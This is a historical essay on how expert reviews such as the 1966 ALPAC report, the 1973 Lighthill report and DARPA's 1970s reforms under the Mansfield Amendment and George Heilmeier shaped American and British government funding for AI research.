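# How expert assessments of AI feasibility have steered government and military investment

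## How a judgement about AI becomes a budget decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. For decades after researchers named the field in the mid-1950s, it grew largely on public money. In the United States, most of that money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the early 1970s), according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Most officials who approve such spending cannot judge the science, so they ask experts what machines will be able to do, and how soon. Governments have started, enlarged and shut down AI programmes after receiving such advice, but it is much harder to show that the advice caused those decisions.

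### The people and their claims

The researchers who know the work best also want the next grant, so funders who suspect bias can hire an outside reviewer. In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, a non-profit that worked for the US Air Force, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led there. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that their programs could solve certain specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) attributed the field's confidence to early successes on simple tasks and to a belief that harder tasks differ only in complexity. Newell and Simon vigorously attacked his conclusions.

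Programme managers work inside the agencies and choose the projects. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider was the first director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which opened in 1962. He had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which he funded generously while at ARPA. He later rejoined its faculty before returning to ARPA for a second term. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competition or promised deliverables. A manager with that much freedom hardly needs an outside report to start a programme. Ministers and legislators, who are further from the science, set the total budgets and attach conditions, and they usually learn of an expert's judgement through someone else's summary.

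Experts give these people several kinds of assessment, and the differences matter for budgets. A feasibility judgement states whether a technical goal can be reached with known or foreseeable methods. A timeline claim states when a capability will arrive, or how likely it is by a given date. The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), a review of translation by computer, includes a letter in which Victor Yngve, who worked on the problem at MIT, separated the two. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but he wrote that it needed basic knowledge nobody yet had, and that it was "anybody's guess how soon" anyone would get it. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, quoted a timeline claim from R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the translation project at Georgetown University. Macdonald predicted freely usable machine translation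 within four to five years.

A forecast that AI is far off can also be a reason to spend. In a 1960 paper, Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980 (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). He took this as a reason to build close partnerships between people and computers in the meantime, with perhaps five years to develop them and fifteen to use them.

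When Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build intelligent computers, Americans who said that Japan might get there first could cite the plan as evidence. A claim that another country is near a capability, or ahead in pursuing it, can lead a government to spend more even when its own experts doubt that the goal is reachable. An official who refuses the money has to answer for the consequences if the rival succeeds.

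### Why a few funders mattered so much

Computers in the 1950s were so expensive and so few that the US Army could list every electronic stored-program machine in use in the country. The National Research Council estimated that government money accounted for roughly three-quarters of the computing field.

AI began with private help. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM added some prestige. IBM seemed the natural patron, but its interest cooled, and around 1960 an internal report firmly opposed broad support for AI. The Air Force and the Navy were already paying for most of Newell and Simon's work. ARPA then funded AI on a larger scale. Project MAC, an ARPA-funded effort at MIT to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few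 specific objectives.

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives three reasons why AI research was so vulnerable when its sponsors changed their minds. A handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large, costly machines, and for decades they produced nothing with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other backers. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. Researchers therefore had to persuade a very small number of people that spectacular success was close. The elite laboratories were the most vulnerable, and Haigh finds that the wider community of AI researchers kept growing through the 1970s.

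### Simon's promise

Herbert Simon made the best-known promise of the period in 1960, in a volume marking the tenth anniversary of the business school at Carnegie Institute of Technology. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reproduces the passage, in which Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions" in a firm or other organisation. He thought duplicating the brain's problem-solving abilities would take less time, and would have been surprised if it took more than a decade. Air Force and Navy money paid for most of the business school's AI research, although Simon's chapter was not a grant application.

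People who quote Simon's prediction about what machines could do tend to leave out its second half, in which he expected economics to determine how they would actually be used. If computers outperformed bookkeepers by a factor of a thousand but stenographers only by a factor of a hundred, a firm would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. For this reason, Muehlhauser thinks people commonly exaggerate the hype in a similar Simon forecast, which had a twenty-year deadline. Langlois thinks the chapter's account of how people and machines would divide up work has held up remarkably well.

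The predicted dates were still wrong. By 1970 no program had the general problem-solving ability of a person, and by 1985 no machine could take over every human function in a firm. Several critics wrote books attacking promises like Simon's. Macdonald at Georgetown, while making a new prediction, readily admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation. A history of AI's booms in Technology's Stories describes the field's promises as rarely kept but essential to its funding. This was a problem for researchers, because reviewers could later judge their results against the forecast that had helped win the grant.

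### The ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first part of the field to go through such a review. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had supported it for about a decade, mainly in the hope of reading Soviet science in English. In October 1963 NSF director Leland Haworth, acting on behalf of all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

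The committee's early choice of standard determined much of the outcome. It held that an agency could justify the research either as science relevant to its mission or as development that clearly promised to cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need. It decided that most of the money had been spent for practical reasons, so it judged the work by the second standard.

ALPAC first asked whether anyone needed machine translation. A House of Representatives committee had heard from 45 information facilities that a lack of translators was limiting their work. ALPAC wrote to the same facilities and got 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the complaint, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts. The government's translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

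Machine translation compared badly with this cheap and plentiful labour. In one test on physics texts, people read raw machine output 21 per cent more slowly than a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editing improved the text but eliminated the savings. Edited machine translation at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33 and the government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding linguistics as a science and practical ways to make human translation faster and cheaper.

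Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the quality of machine translation was poor and the scepticism fair, but faults the committee's method. The committee compared the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration system built to handle only those sentences. It considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, and ignored commerce and other languages. Not all users were unhappy, either. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists there regularly used unedited output because it reached them much sooner than a human translation would.

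The committee put total government spending at about $20 million. Hutchins argues for $12–13 million, because the larger figure includes foreign research, linguistics with little bearing on translation and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment. The programme was substantial on either estimate, and by Hutchins's account the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. A few projects continued, the last of them at the University of Texas until 1975. This is the first clear case in AI of an expert review ending a government programme, although the review was not the only cause.

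### Four tests of influence

A negative report followed by a cut does not prove that the report caused the cut. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence, in this case and in later ones:

1. Did the judgement precede the decision?
2. Do the decision papers cite it?
3. Was another cause sufficient?
4. Did the funder shape the judgement it received?

The CIA's last listed grant to Georgetown ran out in March 1963, a year before ALPAC met, and projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962, so the ALPAC report cannot have ended any of these. But the NSF grants listed in the committee's appendix add up to roughly $1 million for those dated 1962 and $1.5 million for those dated 1964, so at least one sponsor was still increasing its funding while the committee sat.

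Hutchins credits ALPAC with the collapse in funding but quotes no budget paper that names the report as its reason, which would be the best evidence of influence. The closest evidence is a letter of July 1966 printed at the front of the report. In it, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, explained that Pierce had been asked for a separate statement on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. People feared that agencies reading the report in isolation would cut off that subject too. Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for it. The letter shows that senior advisers expected agencies to act on the report, but it doesn't prove that they did.

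The obvious alternative cause is the sponsors' own disappointment. Nelson reported that they had grown steadily more pessimistic and had been reducing their funds for four or five years, and Hutchins (2014) writes that they set up the committee because they were concerned at the lack of progress. That might eventually have been enough to shrink the programme, though it is hard to reconcile with the NSF's growing grants. ALPAC probably turned uneven cuts into general ones and then made them hard to reverse, since for years afterwards researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in machine translation. Other cuts to AI funding also have possible causes besides expert assessments, such as Congress's decision to restrict ARPA to research with a direct military use.

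The three agencies requested the review and paid its $59,000 cost. Two committee members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and given it up, disillusioned, and no member was still active in the field. The committee did hear from researchers who were, but Macdonald complained that it had never discussed the subject with the Georgetown group, whose system it criticised by name. All this may have made the committee more sceptical, but nothing in the record suggests that the agencies dictated its conclusion. There is more reason to suspect that the funder influenced the conclusion of the 1973 Lighthill report on AI in Britain. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Science Research Council commissioned that report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory.

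## The Lighthill report and British research funding, 1971–1982

The laboratory in Haigh's account belonged to the University of Edinburgh. Donald Michie, who had worked with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park, started a small research group there in 1963. By the late 1960s Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world with a serious AI programme. A large grant from the Science Research Council (SRC), the main British funder of university science, paid for the university's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024).

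The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved from Cambridge to join Michie, and relations soon soured. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while his new colleagues wanted to write programs that would help explain the human mind. Gregory left in 1970. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group and later ran the department, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that there were disagreements about the aims of AI from the start. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, also describes friction over administrative work and access to computers.

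### The commission

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, wrote to James Lighthill on 20 September 1971. Although Flowers was commissioning a neutral opinion, his letter included the phrase "plausible charlatans". Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid flow. He had never worked on AI.

Lighthill's published survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), gives the official reason for his appointment. The SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted the view of someone outside the field who knew several disciplines. Howe attributes the appointment to the SRC having heard about the discord at Edinburgh. Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer, Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, because most AI researchers in the United States wrote their programs for it. Bushell writes that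 the SRC worried about the cost of such purchases and about research that had not delivered what researchers had promised. These explanations could all be true, since a council would want outside advice about a quarrelling department that was asking for an expensive foreign machine.

Lighthill spent about two months reading, writing letters and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), drawing on Lighthill's and Michie's papers in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill worked thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He sent Flowers his report in March 1972, and the SRC published it early in 1973 with four replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). For the public version, Lighthill removed every specific comment on British research, so readers could not check what he had told the council about Edinburgh.

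### Automation, robots and the brain

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. He thought this work should meet the same tests as any other engineering. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers built models of the brain or of psychological processes and compared them with experimental data. He found respectable results in both, though fewer than people had hoped.

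The rest went into category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, usually in a tiny world such as a chessboard or a table-top with coloured blocks. Researchers defended this work by arguing that it would supply ideas to both automation and brain science. Lighthill concluded that it was failing to do so, and that without this bridge between them AI was not a single field. He also suggested, tentatively, that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex who wrote the first reply, pointed out that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

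Lighthill compared AI with conventional engineering to show how little AI had achieved. A British automatic landing system used classical control technology, and its makers had convinced the Air Registration Board that its failure rate was below one in ten million. After about 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of a good county club member. On machine translation, Lighthill relied on ALPAC, an earlier expert review for the US government, and thought no later work had shaken its conclusion.

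Lighthill also used the researchers' own timelines against them. Scientists he called able and respected had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He responded by checking older predictions against results, and they had failed. Sutherland replied that wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what a handful of scientists had actually done. He was right about the science, but a council that awards grants also has to decide how far to trust applicants' promises.

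### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of ways a program can combine items of knowledge as it stores more of them. In his reply, Sutherland gave a simple version of the problem, in which a program with n choices at each of r steps has n^r possible paths.

With ten choices at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 paths and a ten-step problem has 10 billion. A computer checking a million paths a second would search all 10 billion in under three hours, but it would need almost 32 years for a fifteen-step problem. A computer ten times faster could search only one step further in the same time.

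Researchers therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which choices a program could ignore. If a heuristic leaves only three of the ten choices at each step, the fifteen-step problem shrinks to about 14 million paths and takes about 14 seconds to search.

Lighthill thought heuristics counted against the field's larger ambitions. He argued that the intelligence in these rules belonged to the people who wrote them, who understood the problem, and that a rule that helped with chess was no help with chemistry. He admired DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, because its designers had built detailed chemical knowledge into it. But he found the evidence "wholly discouraging" for programs meant to solve problems over a wide field. He said most people who had studied such work thought a general system that could learn and handle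 a large body of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century.

Lighthill then predicted that over the next twenty-five years, successful work in automation would move closer to engineering, and brain modelling would move closer to psychology and neurobiology. Category B would keep missing its aims, lose prestige and eventually lose funding, and AI would split apart. He was making this forecast to the SRC, which paid for much of the research in question, and he acknowledged that its decisions could strongly influence the British part of the field. If the SRC believed him and stopped paying for category B, the British part of his forecast would come true whether or not the science was promising.

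### Which objections hold

The most damaging objection was to Lighthill's three categories. Sutherland wanted B to stand for "basic" research into the general principles behind intelligent behaviour in people or machines. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, and wrote that the link between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) also described the field's goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, agreed, and wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem-solving in their own right.

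This objection holds, because Lighthill asked what category B had done for the other two and hardly considered whether it had a subject of its own. The boundaries between the categories were also loose enough to affect his verdict. He praised Terry Winograd's program, which could hold a typed conversation about toy blocks, and accepted that it was a kind of robot. But he credited its main achievement to the psychology of language, which belonged to category C. Sutherland answered that Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in category B. Even expert readers had trouble with the scheme. Michie thought computer chess belonged in category B, while McCarthy thought it belonged in category A.

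Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that AI researchers were taking credit for ideas that had come from elsewhere. For example, Sutherland had described as a recent insight the idea that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had first met that idea sixteen years earlier, when it was already old. He accepted that AI researchers had found at least one general principle, a theorem about guided search, but he did not expect many more.

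Longuet-Higgins, who had helped to build the Edinburgh department, also took Lighthill's side, so the disagreement was not simply between AI researchers and outsiders. He thought AI was scientifically valuable mainly for what it could show about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. His one objection was that Lighthill's survey paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic AI.

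McCarthy and Sutherland were right that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. McCarthy pointed out that reducing it was the usual purpose of a heuristic. Neither of them showed that heuristics would work across a large body of knowledge, but Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet know, and Lighthill was wrong to treat the question as nearly settled. The obstacle was real, though. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* records that researchers in the mid-1980s tried to make a robot assembly system reason about errors in measurement and movement, but failed because of a combinatorial explosion.

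McCarthy also disputed the comparison with automatic landing. That system worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a straight, cleared runway. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and notice any cows on it would need AI. The point was fair, but McCarthy conceded that AI was not nearly ready for the harder task of driving a car in an uncontrolled environment.

Michie objected to Lighthill's procedure. Lighthill listed some fifty people whose writings or comments had helped him, but according to Michie, the leading Americans were on the list only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one. The records in Agar's study support his objection, since the outside experts whom Agar names as consulted all worked in Britain. Nils Nilsson and ten other researchers from American institutions wrote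 to Flowers in May 1973. In June, when the SRC had had the report for more than a year, McCarthy, Michie and Gregory argued with Lighthill in a BBC television debate.

The field's defenders also conceded many of its weaknesses. Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI research, that much of its work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that spending, say, £1 million at once would not be worthwhile. He recommended a PDP-10, training in the United States for young researchers, and five to seven years of generous support for anyone in Britain who proved capable of real scientific work. An official could have accepted Sutherland's entire scientific assessment and still refused to fund Edinburgh. McCarthy complained that some papers announced a computer's latest feat without explaining how the program worked, and he rated AI as "only moderately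 successful".

### How the forecast fared

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990), a former civil servant, reviewed Lighthill's judgements one by one and concluded that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. By then programs could read print, as Lighthill had expected, but commercial products still could not handle most handwriting or continuous speech. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, had succeeded in narrow domains, the kind of progress Lighthill favoured. Lam thought Lighthill had been too pessimistic about machine translation, since the European Commission was using a system that conveyed the meaning of official documents well enough, although people still had to edit its output.

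Machines now do all of these things routinely, so Lighthill's doubts about speech and handwriting were sound for some decades but no longer are. He declined to base any advice on events after 2000, and no general-purpose system of the kind he described appeared before then.

Lighthill's prediction that AI would break up was less accurate. Lam thought the parts of the field had enough in common to deserve their own research effort, and that Lighthill had been wrong to deny it. Lighthill disagreed, and told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". But at Edinburgh, at least, the parts moved closer together in 1998, when the university merged its departments of artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computer science into one school.

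### What the SRC did with the advice

The SRC's own advisers were more favourable. In 1972 a long-range panel of its Computing Science Committee, made up of computer professionals, recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Longuet-Higgins mocked the panel's reasoning, writing that it had grouped an odd assortment of subjects together because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. Lighthill expected the council to read the committee's review alongside his report. He thought that scientists with military funding, as in the United States, tended to hide their disagreements to protect the total budget, and that a poorer country could not afford this.

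The council followed Lighthill's division, funding automation and the study of the nervous system separately, with no funding category for category B. Michie had suggested a similar split in his reply, with the Engineering Board responsible for machine-oriented work and the Science Board for work on the mind, so separate funding was not in itself a hostile idea. But research on general principles now had to be presented as one or the other.

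In 1974 a University of Edinburgh committee under Norman Feather recommended keeping AI but reorganising it. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and moved Michie into a separate research unit, while Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had four academic staff.

Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic" and writes that money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. Howe blames the report for a loss of confidence that lasted a decade. Neither gives grant totals from before and after 1973, nor do Williams and colleagues, who call the following years lean. The staff figure is a poor substitute for grant totals because it leaves out Michie's unit and because two senior researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, left for the computer science department in 1979. Howe also attributes the Feather review to tensions among senior staff,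 which had started well before Flowers wrote his letter.

Research of the kind Lighthill had criticised also continued. Between 1973 and 1976 an Edinburgh team built Freddy II, a robot with a camera and a hand that could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble them into toys. David Warren and his colleagues later wrote an influential compiler for the programming language Prolog on a DECsystem-10, the type of American machine that Michie had asked for. Edinburgh's AI researchers evidently kept some support and got to use the computer they wanted.

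Lam suggests how the report could have done more damage than its wording justified. He had served on a different government research board, and he compared its members to a jury. When they did not understand a subject, they were grateful to anyone who expressed a firm opinion, and they adopted it. Lam thought that most people in the scientific establishment had not read Lighthill's report but knew it was unfavourable, and that this was enough to tip uncertain decisions against AI. Lighthill had refused to write a summary because he believed that only people who read the whole report would benefit from it.

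The analogy comes from someone who was not at the SRC's meetings, but it fits what is known: a general loss of confidence, no clear record of particular cuts, and a favourable panel report that few people remember. Funding was reorganised after Lighthill's judgement and according to his own categories, which is better evidence of influence than exists for ALPAC. It is much harder to say how far total spending fell because of him, since Edinburgh's quarrels and the cost of the computer might have brought some cuts even without his report.

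### Was the verdict independent?

Agar found in the archives that the SRC guided Lighthill towards its preferred conclusion before he began. He also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both findings challenge the long-standing account of Lighthill as an impartial outsider who examined AI and judged that it had fallen short.

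Lighthill's career offers plenty of evidence for the principle. A mathematician, he had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical research centre. According to an obituary that Agar quotes, he delayed a famous 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Given this background, he would probably have been impatient with robots that stacked toy blocks, whatever Flowers had told him.

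This preference does not explain everything. Lighthill approved of category C, which he described as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake, so he can't have been demanding immediate usefulness. He seems to have wanted research to be judged against something outside itself, either a practical task or a body of experimental data. Michie also had practical interests, and in 1969 he and Howe had set up a company to sell the programming language developed in their department. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about this side of Michie's work or chose to disregard it.

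Flowers's letter shows that he had suspicions as head of the SRC before the review started, but Lighthill might have reached the same conclusion without it. The choice of reviewer may have mattered more than any hint from Flowers, because Lighthill had been expressing his views on research in speeches since at least 1962. Lighthill also stayed involved after his report. Agar's documents describe a follow-up group chaired by Flowers, with Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland among its members. Sutherland's presence, and the SRC's decision to print his reply, suggest that Flowers was not trying to exclude dissent. Haigh's claim that the SRC wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Edinburgh is plausible, but the letter alone does not prove it.

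### The 1982 review

By 1982 the government was preparing the Alvey programme, a large investment in computing research that would include AI. The council, now called the Science and Engineering Research Council, asked for a new assessment. Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer delivered it in October. They judged that Lighthill's report had been right for its day, and they recommended that Edinburgh receive a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".

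Lighthill had listed both men among the people who helped him, and Needham had supported him in print in 1973. Their praise for the old report therefore counts for little, but their recommendation to spend more at Edinburgh carries more weight because they did not dispute the original criticism. After the Alvey money arrived, the department grew from four academic staff to fifteen.

John Kingman, the council's chairman, sent the review to Lighthill, who replied on 17 November 1982. Lighthill was unhappy with plans that would have AI "dabble in the neurosciences, which are prospering, at the expense of British industry". He also denied that he had harmed Edinburgh, and wrote that his report had greatly helped AI there to flourish because it created an atmosphere in which the university could reorganise the work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Michie had accepted the university's offer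 of early retirement that year. Lighthill had an obvious interest in describing the outcome as a success, and a letter from 1982 can't establish what Flowers wanted in 1971. But it shows that Lighthill counted Michie's removal from the centre of British AI among the benefits of his report.

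## The Pentagon tightens its AI funding, 1969–1976

Congress restricted military research in November 1969, and from then on the Pentagon's research managers had to justify grants they had previously made on trust. Some histories trace the American AI cuts of the 1970s to Lighthill's report, but the restriction came almost two years before Flowers wrote to Lighthill.

### Grants on trust

IPTO, the ARPA office that paid for most American AI research, had a budget of $9 million in 1962 and $23 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council. Its staff consisted of a director and a few programme managers and administrators. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI programme of the 1980s, the office often dealt with a proposal in weeks, and sometimes in days. A programme manager with an idea had to convince only the directors of IPTO and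 ARPA.

The office preferred large groups to individual researchers. It built up eight university "centers of excellence" and gave at least three of them generous contracts at three-year intervals. Project MAC at MIT received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Licklider worked on its proposal with a former MIT colleague, Robert Fano, then apparently reviewed it without outside advice and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. Allen Newell, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled telling ARPA about his plans only in general terms. Once the grant arrived, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

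IPTO's long contracts allowed graduate students to finish their doctorates, and its managers knew the field well enough to recognise promising work. But the office usually filled its vacancies by inviting people from the circle it funded, and Roland and Shiman argue that this kept out anyone with a different view of computing. They also found that even researchers outside the circle seldom complained, because ARPA's results were so good. Those results came mainly from time-sharing, computer graphics and networks. AI produced results more slowly, but IPTO's directors kept supporting it because they believed in it.

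### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted to reduce the Pentagon's hold on academic science. During the Vietnam War many people thought the Defense Department was out of control, and Mansfield believed it would do better if it kept to its main business. In November 1969 Congress adopted his restriction as section 203 of the annual defence authorisation, *Public Law 91-121*. The department could not spend that year's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

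Roland and Shiman describe the law as a ban on basic research, but its text was less restrictive. Officials could approve even the most theoretical project if its military connection was clear enough, and the law did not define "direct", "apparent" or "specific".

Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to find out how the Pentagon was applying the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, delivered to him in June 1970, describes a review of research projects that had no common standard. The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of the roughly 6,600 basic research projects examined across the department. Only 220 of those involved money from the current year, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the research funds available. The Navy dropped a fourteen-year study of how to prevent tooth decay. Army headquarters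 reinstated 14 of the 28 current projects that one of its offices had rejected.

ARPA disqualified no projects. Its director told the auditors that each project needed at least one military application, and its staff thought that a clear description of the work would make the application obvious. The auditors doubted some of ARPA's justifications. They questioned a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioural science, which seemed to them better suited to the NSF. Officials in the armed services admitted that nearly any research could pass as relevant if someone described it in the right words.

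The strict rule lasted less than a year. In October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that the Secretary of Defense see "a potential relationship" between a project and the work of the armed forces. The connection no longer had to be direct, apparent or specific, and the department that wanted to spend the money now judged whether it existed. The same law called for more federal support of basic science, with a larger share going through the NSF. Congress made the softer rule permanent law in 1988. *Research and Engineering Generally*, in the current U.S. Code, is weaker still and requires only that a project be "of potential interest" to the department.

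Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates the legislation to 1973 and mentions it together with ARPA's renaming as DARPA, which happened in 1972. A 1973 date would put the restriction in the same year as Lighthill's report, but the statutes show that Congress had imposed and relaxed it before Lighthill started work.

The amendment still changed what researchers and managers told Congress. Larry Roberts, who directed IPTO from 1969 to 1973, recalled extra paperwork and needing more development projects, which were easier to defend than research. ARPA rewrote its submissions on AI to emphasise possible impact over theory. Some programme managers thought the law required only new wording. Congress therefore got a more practical picture of AI, whether or not the laboratories had changed their work.

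### What happened to the money

The surviving totals cover all of DARPA or all of computing, so they give only a rough idea of how AI funding changed. Robert Fossum, a later director of DARPA, told Congress in 1981 that the agency's funding had fallen steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976. Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. IPTO's total budget then stagnated until 1977.

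IPTO's funding also shifted from basic towards applied research. The Pentagon classifies basic research as 6.1 and "exploratory development", the next step towards a usable product, as 6.2. In the 1960s all of IPTO's money was 6.1. Roland and Shiman put the split at about 60 per cent basic and 40 per cent applied at the start of the 1970s, and say that the shares had essentially reversed by the second half of the decade. The budget for 1980 was 42 per cent basic and 58 per cent applied.

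The National Research Council dates the change earlier. By its account, exploratory development already made up more than half of IPTO's budget in the early 1970s and accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971. Building the ILLIAC IV supercomputer and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, took a significant part of the 1972 budget. If that is right, some of the move towards applications came from building hardware rather than from any judgement about AI.

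Much of the basic research that DARPA stopped funding moved to the NSF, which also supported AI topics such as pattern recognition. But the NSF used peer review and mostly funded individual projects, so a large laboratory that had depended on one ARPA contract could not easily replace it with small grants.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier became director of DARPA around the beginning of 1975. He was an electrical engineer who had worked on liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA and then supervised electronics and computing research at the Pentagon. He had no ties to the AI laboratories. In DARPA's interview *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), he recalled finding some fine AI research, some that would take a very long time, and little that helped national security.

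Heilmeier read every DARPA order, the last document before the agency committed money, and expected each proposal to answer a set of questions he called his catechism. As he recalled in 2007, applicants had to explain without jargon what they were trying to do, how people currently did it, and what was new in their approach. They also had to say what difference success would make to national security, what the risks were, how long the work would take and what it would cost, and to propose "midterm and final exams" by which DARPA could measure progress. Roland and Shiman print a somewhat different list, which leaves out national security and puts more weight on milestones.

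Previously, a researcher could win a grant with a good reputation and a general direction. To answer Heilmeier's questions, every applicant had to say how long the work would take, and DARPA could then hold the applicant to that timeline.

A group of AI researchers told Heilmeier that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He thought this irresponsible. He was scornful when researchers said they were too busy to write proposals, and when they said AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself. Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO in 1974, clashed with him and left. DARPA had trouble finding a successor, and the post went to Dave Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics. The AI researchers objected to Russell's lack of standing in their field but could not stop the appointment.

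Heilmeier asked the laboratories to identify Morse code operators by the rhythm of their keying, and to detect submarines from the wavy lines that underwater listening equipment drew on paper, as some Navy specialists could do by eye. By his own account, researchers were "reasonably successful" at both. He also supported a simulated Navy command centre and the development of computers to run LISP, the programming language that John McCarthy had created for AI. Researchers willing to do this kind of work could do well under him.

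Heilmeier remembered a bargain in which the universities worked on near-term problems and DARPA kept funding their basic research. Roland and Shiman write that he cut basic AI research. Both accounts can be true if DARPA kept funding such research but spent less on it. Heilmeier was describing his own conduct thirty years later, so Roland and Shiman are probably more reliable on whether funding fell.

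Heilmeier wanted to know what DARPA could do with AI "now, not 20 years from now", a question an official could ask while fully expecting the technology to succeed eventually. Lighthill, by contrast, had made a scientific forecast about general-purpose programs. Heilmeier's requirement that AI be useful soon was close to the standard that the ALPAC committee had applied to machine translation.

Heilmeier said that he did not understand some of the research, and that DARPA "brought in some people who could do some evaluations". He did not name these reviewers or describe their findings, so it is impossible to tell whether they changed his mind or he had already decided. His own explanation relies much more on the lack of proposals and military results than on the evaluations.

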